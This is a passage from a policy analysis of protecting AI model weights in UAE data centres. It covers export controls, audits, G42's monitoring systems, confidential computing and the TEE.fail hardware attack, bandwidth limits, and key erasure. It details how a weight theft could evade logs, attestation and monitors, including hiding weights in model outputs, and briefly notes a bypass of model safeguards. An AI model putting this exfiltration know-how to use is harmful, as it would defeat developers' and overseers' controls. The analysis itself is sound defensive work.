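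G42's approved status does not exempt it from the new limit, because that limit belongs to the end-use controls that the July rule left in force. The limit also covers chips already in place. If a data centre in Abu Dhabi began renting a thousand H100s to a Chinese firm, the owner or operator would need a licence even for chips that had arrived legally years before, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

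This restores some of the leverage that Washington gave up in July, but only over Chinese access. The rule's provisions on indirect use come closest to covering models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the rented chips and supplies AI models to a Chinese company. An Emirati firm that ran an American model on rented chips and passed it on to a partner in Shenzhen could therefore bring the data centre it rents from under the limit. But the rule regulates the supply of computing power, and it would cover such a transfer only if the data centre had reason to know of it. It does not stop an Emirati agency from copying weights for its own use.

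BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements, or a lower place in the export control system. For the UAE, that could mean losing its A:5 status. Unlike a licence or the contract between Microsoft and G42, this threat applies to the host state itself. Washington has so far made it only over evasion of this rule, but making the same threat over stolen weights would give a host government a clear reason to keep its intelligence services out of the server halls.

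It is unclear how firmly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

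### Are model weights an export?

No American rule now in force requires a licence for weights as such. The November rule deleted the control on them, code 4E091, which BIS had never enforced. Sending weights abroad probably still counts as an export of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a "release" of technology under the regulations. But technology on no control list can go to most countries, including the UAE, without a licence. The main exceptions concern forbidden uses and users, such as weapons programmes and Chinese military intelligence.

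OpenAI could therefore load its newest model onto servers in Abu Dhabi without asking the Commerce Department, as long as it had no reason to expect a forbidden use. It might still choose to consult the government, as Microsoft did over G42.

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells the company that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors to China.

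On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export its Mythos and Fable models or provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had reportedly learned of a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

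The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. During the eighteen days the controls were in force, copying either model to a server in Abu Dhabi would have required a licence.

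Lawyers doubt that the letter was lawful, but their doubts mostly concern users who only send questions to a model over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as a service outside export control. Unlike those users, a data centre that runs Fable receives the weights, so the government would have a stronger case for controlling copies of weights in the Gulf than it had for cutting off Anthropic's customers. It might still lose, because the letter rested partly on a provision about military intelligence in named countries such as China and Russia, which would be a strange basis for stopping a shipment to a partner in group A:5.

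An is-informed letter could also come too late. It can forbid a developer to send a new model to Abu Dhabi and may forbid the operator to move an existing copy within the country, but it cannot recover a copy that an Emirati agency has already taken. Such letters also have a drawback for the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that an abrupt cut-off encourages other countries to look for alternatives, as Europe did when it built its own satellite navigation system. A government that has suddenly lost access to a model has more reason to want the weights on its own soil, and perhaps under its own control.

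A bill to control exports of AI models, which Michael McCaul supported in 2024, lapsed without becoming law. The main proposal in the Congress that ends in January 2027 is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. This would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, since BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The act would not put model weights back on the control list. If it does not pass before that Congress ends, it would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

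BIS added an entry for weights in January 2025 without a new law and could do so again. A new entry might face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they do. Those protections would matter most to developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. A company placing a private copy in a rented data hall in Abu Dhabi is not publishing anything, so a rule limited to such transfers would probably be easier to defend.

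## Can outsiders check that the promises are kept?

A contract or an export rule deters a breach only if someone is likely to discover the breach. Microsoft, G42 and BIS can each check part of what happens at the Emirati sites, and G42 is developing a system that would let American officials monitor its chips from abroad. The people who designed these checks mostly worried about Chinese firms getting American computing power, but a check that protects model weights would have to reveal that someone had copied a file.

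### Company audits

Microsoft's contract lets it audit how G42 uses its technology. An auditor could compare G42's customer records with the computing time that Microsoft's own systems recorded, so G42 would find it hard to hide a large customer. Microsoft would see the results, but no published term obliges it to share them with either government. Such an audit is also unlikely to uncover a theft of model weights, because it covers G42's conduct as a customer, and a thief would copy the weights from servers that Microsoft runs.

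The outside tests of these sites are less independent than they can sound. CSIS, relying on Albergotti, wrote that US Defense Department contractors audit the G42 data centres that Microsoft operates. But Albergotti's 2024 article describes G42 hiring the contractors to test its own data centres. G42 therefore probably chose the sites, agreed what the testers could try and received the findings. It has not published them, and there is no sign that the Pentagon saw them. The testers were looking for gaps that Chinese or other intruders might use, which an Emirati official with a warrant would not need.

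### How many inspectors does BIS have?

Officers posted abroad by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) make two kinds of visit, according to the bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. In a pre-licence check, an officer checks whether a buyer is genuine before the Commerce Department decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, an officer confirms that the goods arrived and that the recipient is using them lawfully. Post-shipment verifications also cover goods that needed no licence, so BIS can still inspect G42's chips under the July 2026 rule.

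That rule reduces the opportunities for pre-licence checks, because companies on the approved list no longer have to apply for chip licences. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that it would receive about 50 fewer applications a year. Exporters must still examine end users and keep records, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), which advises clients of the law firm Skadden. But the rule sets no timetable for inspections and does not require G42 or the American companies to report on their sites.

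BIS took a stricter approach in 2024, when it created a scheme to pre-approve foreign data centres. It planned to consider whether an applicant accepted on-site checks by American officials, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), and it also expected the applicant's government to give assurances. Emirati officials told CSIS that the scheme was a promising step. Neither G42 nor BIS has announced any agreement to inspections in return for the company's approved status in 2026.

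The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people for this work. Its list of overseas posts includes eleven export control officers, one at the US consulate in Dubai. The BIS *ECO* page for Dubai says that officer covers the six Gulf monarchies, eight other countries from Malta to Yemen, and Iran. The International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* also mentions a single officer in Dubai.

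The overseas staff has probably grown since BIS drew up that list. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of export control officers abroad at 12. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas, though that figure may include staff other than export control officers. He asked for money to raise the number to 65 and said enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Some of the newer officials may work in the Gulf, but BIS has not said how many.

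BIS does not appear to publish how often it inspects data centres in the Gulf. The nearest available figure is from the Commerce Department's inspector general, which reported that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG 2026). The Gulf should be easier to cover, since most of its advanced chips are going to a handful of large sites. Even one officer could visit each site several times a year if inspections in other countries were postponed.

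During a visit, an officer can compare serial numbers with shipping records, ask about customers and look at the guards and locks. G42 could hardly fake several hundred racks of processors, so a visit gives good evidence that the chips are in place. But the officer cannot search a computer without the operator's consent, and the Emirati government could insist on advance notice or send its own people along.

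Kessler's examples of successful enforcement show that BIS is good at finding illegal sales. They involved chipmaking equipment, chip design software, car electronics, and servers that three people allegedly diverted through Southeast Asia. Such sales usually leave invoices, payments or shipping records, but copying a file does not.

### G42's own records

Between visits, G42 keeps the most detailed record of what happens at its sites. G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) combines physical barriers, staff screening, separation of regulated systems from others, and constant logging. The company monitors computing loads in real time, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

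A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that these measures provide "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". The company has not explained who can verify them. It collects the logs, decides which events are suspicious, and reports to American officials. G42 has not claimed that the system also sends copies of the logs abroad immediately. If it doesn't, an employee with enough access could delete an entry before any outsider saw it.

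In a press release about its chip licence, G42 (2025) called the RTE "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, but its later statement says that it developed the RTE under the guidance of both the American and the Emirati governments. BIS has published neither an approval nor the guidelines. Approval would mean that BIS engineers had found the design adequate, but it would not show that the staff follow it. Because the Emirati government was involved, its officials may know how the logging works, which would help anyone trying to avoid it.

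The RTE could record a theft only on servers that G42 runs. American operators control the servers at Microsoft's sites and are due to control those at Stargate UAE, so they would hold the relevant logs there. If a developer let Core42 run a private model on Core42's own servers, G42 would both guard the weights and keep the record of who had opened them.

### The Common Operating Picture

After the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop" the Common Operating Picture (COP), a system meant to give outsiders a view of G42's records. It would confirm where the company's American chips are, who physically controls them, and whether their use is authorised. It would also give regulators a way to raise questions.

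The COP is probably in an early trial, but it is unclear how much of it exists. The UAE Embassy describes a pilot that already gives American partners "real-time, verifiable visibility" over the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that G42 had "agreed to build" the system and that it could give American policymakers "total transparency". G42's November 2025 press release also mentioned "a common operating picture", but this may have meant only a shared understanding between the two governments. Neither government has named the American agency that has access, and no independent tester has reported on the system.

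G42 plans to track the use of its clusters by tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. It has not published its method, but a common way to protect such records is for each server to sign a record of every job with a secret key and add a digital fingerprint of the previous record. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, and a partner who holds an earlier copy can detect the change.

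This protects a record after the server has made it. It does not reveal a job that bypassed the logging software, and anyone who controlled the keys could sign a false record. G42 has not said who will hold the keys. If the chipmaker kept them inside the chips, G42 would find it much harder to invent records than if its own staff managed the keys.

Even a perfect record of tokens would miss the copying of weights, because an administrator can copy the file without running the model. The COP might expose the theft later if the stolen model ran on monitored chips and produced tokens that no customer had paid for. A ministry could avoid detection by running the model on its own chips, which it can now import without a licence. G42 describes the COP as covering its own infrastructure, and Helberg mentioned clusters "used and owned by G42". By those descriptions, the COP would not cover chips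 that Microsoft owns, though the embassy's wording includes all American AI chips in the UAE.

Detailed American access would also conflict with one of G42's selling points, Core42's promise to customers that foreign governments will not be able to read their data. G42 could keep both promises by showing its American partners only customer names and amounts of computing, but the partners would then have to trust G42 about who the customers were and what they were doing.

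Helberg called the COP "a voluntary framework". G42 could therefore cut back or end American access without breaking any known rule, and the Emirati government could tell it to. That would be more awkward before April 2027, when G42's approved status comes up for renewal, than afterwards.

### Checking where the chips are

A location check relies less on the owner's word, because the evidence comes from the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version based on response times. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

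Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, round trip, must be less than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 60 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi, roughly 6,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Timing replies to several servers in different places narrows the area further.

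The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine in Abu Dhabi could then answer for a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. They point out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if the host let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests combining both approaches, with a video check or site visit whenever the delays look wrong.

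In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips that American companies export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and like the Remote Access Security Act it will lapse if it is still pending in January 2027. Nvidia has developed monitoring software, but companies such as G42 can choose whether to install it.

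A location check would make it much harder to smuggle processors out of the UAE. It would not detect the theft of model weights, since the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

### Would anyone notice a copied file?

A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes onto a portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second, or in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit network connection. The thief could also spread the copying over several days to avoid attention, unless the operator limited how much data could leave the site.

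The operator's access logs are the most likely place to find a trace of a theft. Even there, it may look ordinary, because servers routinely read the whole file when they start up or when the operator adds capacity. A careful security team might notice a copy going to an unfamiliar machine, or an administrator working at an odd hour. If someone tampered with the hardware instead, the logs might contain no sign of it. No published rule requires Microsoft, OpenAI or Oracle to show these logs to BIS.

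The checks compare as follows.

| Check | Who runs it | What it records | Who sees the record | Could G42 or the UAE alter or withhold it? | Would it reveal copied weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of G42 | Microsoft | G42's customers and computing use | Microsoft | G42 could withhold its own records, but not Microsoft's | Very unlikely |
| Tests by US defence contractors | G42 | Weak points in its defences | G42 | Yes | No |
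| BIS visits | BIS | Chips, users and visible security | BIS | The UAE could delay or refuse a visit | Very unlikely |
| RTE | G42 | Access, staff and computing loads | G42; American access is unclear | Yes | Only on servers that G42 runs, if the logs are honest |
| COP (pilot) | G42 | Chip locations, workloads and tokens | G42 and unnamed American partners | G42 could end access; changing old records may be hard | No, but it might show later use of a stolen model |
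| Location checks (proposed) | Probably the chipmaker or BIS | Rough location of each chip | Whoever runs the check | They could block replies, but would need a chip's key to fake one | No |
| Access logs | The site's operator | Who opened the weight files | The operator | The UAE could cut the line; changing copies held abroad would be hard | Possibly |

A clean record from most of these checks is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone has copied a model in Abu Dhabi, and expects the checks to catch one theft in ten. After a year without an alarm, the official should still put the chance at about 9 percent. If the checks caught nine thefts in ten, the chance would fall to about 1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the checks on weights are probably closer to catching one theft in ten, and the checks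 on chips closer to nine in ten.

People may provide better evidence than sensors. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and both have long been used in other fields. An engineer might know of a copy that no log recorded, but could face years in prison in the UAE for disclosing confidential data. An American operator could reduce that risk by interviewing its staff after they had left the country for good.

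### When someone refuses a check

Supporters of the Gulf projects can reply that a check can be useful without catching the theft itself. American officials would become suspicious if G42 turned inspectors away, if the COP stopped working or if a day's logs were missing, and G42 has a great deal to lose if that happens.

This argument works well for chips. Moving thousands of processors takes time, so BIS could respond to a refused inspection while most of them were still there. It announced a procedure for such cases in October 2022. If a foreign government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS starts adding the company due to be checked to a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to the Entity List, which would cut it off from most American technology.

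Such deadlines are far too long for a theft that takes half an hour. A government that had secretly copied a model would also have no reason to refuse an inspection afterwards, since the inspectors would find every chip in its rack.

A break in live monitoring is a stronger signal because it can coincide with the theft, but its strength depends on how often the connection fails for innocent reasons. An unexplained hour-long outage while the servers kept running should alarm the operator if the line from Abu Dhabi to Virginia has never failed before, but it means little if the line fails every month. The war makes innocent failures more likely, through power cuts, jamming and damaged cables. Besides a backup link, an operator could install sealed recorders on site for its own staff to examine later.

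After a serious gap, the safest course would be to assume that the weights had leaked, even without proof. The operator could then keep newer models off the site until it could explain the gap, which would limit any loss to the models already there.

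## Can technology keep the weights secret from the host?

Inspectors would probably miss a copied file, so a developer would do better to prevent copying or make the copy useless. In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that nobody could yet encrypt weights while they were in use, Free Malaysia Today reported. Chipmakers have since partly solved this with confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a running program from the machine's operators.

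Nvidia first offered confidential computing on its H100 generation of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Those chips encrypted data moving between the server's main processor and the GPUs but left traffic among the GPUs readable, according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic too, across up to eight GPUs. Eight B300 GPUs, which belong to that generation, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so an AI model with two trillion weights at one byte each would just fit inside one protected group.

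### How the weights arrive and unlock

Suppose OpenAI wanted to run a model in Abu Dhabi without letting anyone there read its weights. With confidential computing, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI encrypts the weights in the United States and sends the file to Abu Dhabi. The key stays on a server at home.
2. The operator in Abu Dhabi starts a protected virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the main processor encrypts. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
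3. The main processor and the GPU each sign a report on their own state. Each signature relies on a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. A service outside the country compares the reports with a list of approved hardware and software. Nvidia runs such a service for its GPUs.
5. If everything matches, OpenAI's server sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel into the protected machine.
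6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and encrypts them again for the short trip to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them and stores them where only approved programs can read them.

Engineers call the signed reports and the checks on them remote attestation. If it works as designed, an administrator in Abu Dhabi who knows every password sees only encrypted data. A prosecutor who ordered local staff to hand over the model would get a file that nobody in the country could open, because the key would be on a server beyond the reach of Emirati police. The security services would also have less reason to bribe or threaten an engineer who could not read the weights.

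Holding the key abroad gives less control once the model is running. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the check typically happens once, at startup. After that the machine has the key, and OpenAI could not take it back by switching off its server in Virginia unless it had designed the software to require repeated approval.

### What stays readable

The GPU does not encrypt the weights in its memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would slow the chip too much. Instead, access rules limit which programs can read them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) warn in *CloakLM* that someone who probed the hardware directly or bypassed its built-in software could still recover the weights. Smith's statement is therefore still literally true where the calculation happens, though far fewer people can exploit this weakness than in 2024.

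Much of the hardware in the UAE may not support confidential computing. Microsoft's first Emirati purchases included the A100, which came out before Nvidia introduced the feature. According to Nvidia's white paper, confidential computing on the newer GPUs needs a suitable Intel or AMD main processor. Nvidia lists the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 as the Blackwell products that support it. The GB300 systems that Microsoft, G42 and Stargate UAE have ordered use Nvidia's own main processor, Grace, which appears in neither the white paper nor that list. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents a later product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as the one that extends the protection to a whole rack. If these lists are complete, the first phase of Stargate UAE will open without confidential computing on its main chips. Nvidia could have made other arrangements for these customers, but no published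 term of the Emirati projects requires confidential computing.

The system is also proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study by IBM researchers. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that customers using the B300 cannot yet verify the software that connects the GPUs to one another, or its settings, by remote attestation. The site's operator runs that software, so if OpenAI ran a model on servers that Oracle managed, it would have to take Oracle's word for that part.

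### The cost in speed

Developers have been reluctant to use confidential computing partly because it slows their models down. Jain and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 10 to 20 percent and say that most inference today runs without the protection. More recent tests on Blackwell chips suggest that careful engineering can reduce the slowdown well below that range. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same server with the protection on and off.

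| Test | Hardware | Work | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference, before fixes | 13–27% |
| Nvidia | B300 | Inference, tuned software | 1–7.5% |

Nearly all the speed loss comes from moving data in and out of the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, the calculations ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but a standard program took 287 seconds to load a model of about 120 billion weights. A program written for the encrypted connection took 8.4 seconds. In one inference test, changing a single setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed.

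All three teams work for companies that sell confidential computing or products built on it, and Yin and Wang say their main figures come from single runs. Still, two of the three found losses in the low single digits with tuned software. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would cost $37.9 billion, so a 3 percent loss would waste about $1.1 billion. An operator might be tempted to switch the protection off, but the developer could prevent this by refusing to send its key to any machine running without it.

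### When the host can touch the machine

In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University found a cheap way to defeat the check that releases the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's main processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. It used second-hand parts and cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers used it to extract the secret key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. With that key they could forge a report from an unprotected machine, and they passed Nvidia's check while running programs without protection.

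If a thief did this in Abu Dhabi, the developer's server in Virginia would receive a valid-looking report and send the decryption key to a machine that the thief could read, so keeping the key abroad would not help. The thief would not need to break into the GPU.

The researchers did not steal a commercial model, and they needed physical access to the server and control of its software. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory. But the difference between $1,000 and $170,000 for equipment would matter little to a state security service compared with getting someone into the server hall, and the host state has the best chance of doing that.

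The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that they are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix, according to The Hacker News. Nvidia's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but its goals include protection against devices attached to memory connections. Two months after the latest edition was published, the researchers announced that they had bypassed the protection with such a device. SecurityWeek reported that Nvidia's system was vulnerable because it relies on Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines.

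A software update will not fix this. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix needs new hardware. Servers that arrive in the Gulf with the weakness will probably keep it for as long as they run.

For now, the protection depends on good guards. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the design protects against the hosting company's administrators but assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine won't tamper with the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends placing such machines with a neutral third party that has no reason to cheat, and suggests large cloud companies. Microsoft would fit that description, but the police in Abu Dhabi could order its guards to stand aside.

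Developers can make the attack harder. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving only individual processors known to be in secure places, so that a key extracted from any other machine would be useless. Restarts can also warn of tampering, because an intruder would normally have to switch a server off to fit a device to its memory. The server would then need its key again, and the developer could withhold it until a trusted engineer had looked inside. This would work well when restarts are rare, but a missile strike or a power failure might restart thousands of servers at once, just after the trusted engineers had left the country.

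### Limiting what can leave by cable

A limit on outbound data can protect weights even if a thief can read them. The operator lets a group of chips exchange data quickly among themselves but gives the group only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips whose outside connection is fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the group to help train a model elsewhere. They think operators could build this with minor changes to existing equipment.

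A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying the file out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

The slower limit is practical for text, which needs little bandwidth. Eight GPUs producing a total of 8,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, would need only a quarter of a megabit per second. Images and video would need far more.

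The limit has to apply to each small group of chips. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW might hold 100,000 chips, or 12,500 groups of eight. At the same rate, their answers would add up to 3.2 gigabits per second, and a limit on the site's main line would have to allow at least that much. Someone could then copy out the whole model in under an hour and a half. Even with a limit on each group, 185 groups leaking different parts of the file at once could get it all out in a day, so the operator would also have to stop any one administrator from controlling many groups.

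A thief might also hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check answers for this. The check is intended to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The paper presents this as a step from SL3 to SL4, the security level meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state cyber agencies.

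The limit only slows traffic on a cable, so it doesn't stop a thief who can read the weights and plug in a portable drive. Copying the example model onto the drive would still take about half an hour. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a group of security specialists called the SL5 Task Force, requires physical limits on data leaving the protected area and encrypted disks for anything larger than the limit allows. A guard at such a site would see disks come and go for legitimate reasons, so the operator would have to account for each one.

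The limit would also fail in a takeover of the building, because soldiers or technicians could connect their own cable on the fast side of it. Only the encryption would then protect the weights.

### Guards, staff and tamper detection

The remaining defences try to keep people away from the machines. The table shows how far each would go.

| Measure | While the operator controls the site | If the host's forces control the building |
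|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Keeps weights from administrators and hackers | Holds until someone tampers with the hardware |
| Decryption keys held abroad | Leave local staff with nothing to hand over | Still work for stored copies, not for running ones |
| Limits on outbound data | Slow a theft by cable | Fail |
| Guarded enclosure | Keeps out landlords' staff and visitors | Delays entry |
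| Vetted staff | Reduce the risk of an insider | Fail, as staff may be removed or detained |
| Two-person rule | Stops one person acting alone | Fails, unless the second approval comes from abroad |
| Tamper detection | Reveals an opened rack | Works only if it also destroys keys by itself |
| Emergency erasure | Removes every readable copy | Works if it starts in time or needs no signal |

Smith's "vault within a vault" was an enclosure of this kind. The draft SL5 standard asks for a much stricter one. Visitors would enter through lobbies with two sets of doors, so that nobody could slip in behind an authorised person. Shielded racks would block the faint radio signals from electronics, which an eavesdropper might interpret. Only software approved in advance could run inside. These measures would not keep troops out for long, but a strong door could give the operator the few minutes it needed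 to erase the keys.

An enclosure protects the weights only if the people allowed into it can be trusted. The draft sorts staff into five tiers by access, and those with the most access go through background checks and interviews with people who know them. According to the draft, private companies probably can't vet staff well enough against the most capable states without government help. Vetting is even harder in Abu Dhabi, so an operator there could let a handful of engineers into the protected area and have all other employees work outside it.

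The draft requires a two-person rule for the most sensitive areas, so that nobody is ever alone with the machines. The rule works well against one corrupt technician. A security service could pressure two people, especially if both lived in the UAE, though each would have to worry that the other might report it. The operator can strengthen the rule by keeping one of the two in Virginia and requiring that person to approve any release of keys. The Emirati state could not order that person to agree, although it could detain engineers in Abu Dhabi to pressure the company.

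Seals, cameras and sensors can show that someone has opened a rack, but an alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can respond. The host state could cut the connection or ignore the alarm. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, without needing a guard or a connection. They estimated in 2024 that one version of their wider design for secure add-on hardware could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed a tamper-proof module for weights among the most important things for the industry to develop. A self-destructing enclosure would occasionally destroy expensive chips by mistake, and G42, their likely owner, might object.

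### Erasing the keys

In an emergency, an operator can make the encrypted files on its disks useless by destroying the keys, each a few dozen bytes long, instead of wiping terabytes of data. According to Nvidia's white paper, the keys that protect a running machine disappear when the operator shuts down the virtual machine or resets the GPU. Cutting the power has the same effect. Staff could therefore protect the model as they left by pressing a button that shut off the racks, even if the telephone lines were down.

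Erasing from abroad is less certain, because the host state can cut the connection before the command arrives. The operator could avoid this problem by setting the protected machine to request permission from Virginia to continue every few minutes, and to shut down if it received no reply. Cutting the connection would then trigger the erasure. This would work even with troops in the building, provided that nobody had already tampered with the hardware.

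It is hard to choose how long the machine should wait. A ten-minute wait would be shorter than the half hour it takes to copy the example model, but any cable fault longer than ten minutes would also switch the service off. A one-day wait would keep the service running through most faults, but it would also give an intruder a day to work on the machine. During the war with Iran, operators would have been under the greatest pressure to lengthen the wait just when a seizure was most plausible.

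### Which security level is within reach

Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those are the attackers that define SL3. Others have made no public security commitment. The same report says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. RAND similarly concluded in 2024 that defending weights against the most capable states would need much more investment over the following years.

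SL5 is still at the stage of drafts and proposals. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It consulted security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, who are named on the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. According to the task force's standard, current commercial AI chips fall short. On Blackwell, for example, protection of the GPU's memory depends on the main processor, which Chuang and colleagues attacked. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the government draw up guidelines for protecting weights and test them in one of its own facilities. No company appears to have claimed SL5 for a commercial site anywhere, and these proposals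 suggest that none has reached it.

A site that serves the public could not meet the draft standard, even if it were in Texas. The draft requires a network with no outside connections, intended for training models and using them inside the company. OpenAI wants Stargate UAE to answer requests from outside the company.

The security level a Gulf site can achieve depends on the attacker. With confidential computing, limits on outbound data and a small, well-vetted staff, an operator could plausibly reach SL3 against criminals, corrupt employees and remote foreign hackers, and meet some SL4 requirements. The Emirati state would be harder to stop, because its security services could reach the machines through a warrant, a cooperative landlord or a maintenance visit, and the published attack on the hardware needs only cheap equipment. Today's technology can prevent them from getting the weights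 simply by ordering an employee to copy a file, but it would probably not stop a patient operation with repeated access to the servers.

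## Has a promise ever stood in for jurisdiction elsewhere?

Encryption cannot yet protect model weights from a state whose agents have physical access to the machines, so the security of weights in Abu Dhabi depends partly on the Emirati government choosing not to access them. Governments have kept valuable things on each other's soil before, including state records and nuclear bombs, and have relied on different combinations of promises, guards and locks to protect them.

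Jurisdiction lets a state's police enter a building, arrest the people inside, make them hand things over, and stop anyone else, such as a burglar or a foreign spy, from doing the same. A contract such as Microsoft's with G42 gives a company a claim for money but none of these powers.

### What immunity can do

A host state can promise by treaty not to use its legal powers in a particular place. The best-known example is the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which bars the host's police from entering an embassy without the ambassador's consent. The host still controls the street outside, the electricity supply and the police who guard the gate.

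An embassy's immunity works only when the host government chooses to respect it. In June 2012 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's embassy in London. British police wanted to arrest him but did not go in until Ecuador invited them, almost seven years later. In Tehran in November 1979, students overran the American embassy and took hostages, and Iran's new government backed them. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to free the hostages and return the building and its documents, but Iran held the hostages until January 1981 and never returned the documents. The students pieced together shredded intelligence files and published them.

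Unlike the known contracts, a treaty could still make an Emirati search warrant invalid inside the Abu Dhabi server hall that holds the model weights. Local staff would then have legal grounds to refuse the warrant, and any forced entry would openly breach a promise to the United States. But a treaty would not stop an intelligence officer from secretly recruiting a technician.

### Estonia's records in Luxembourg

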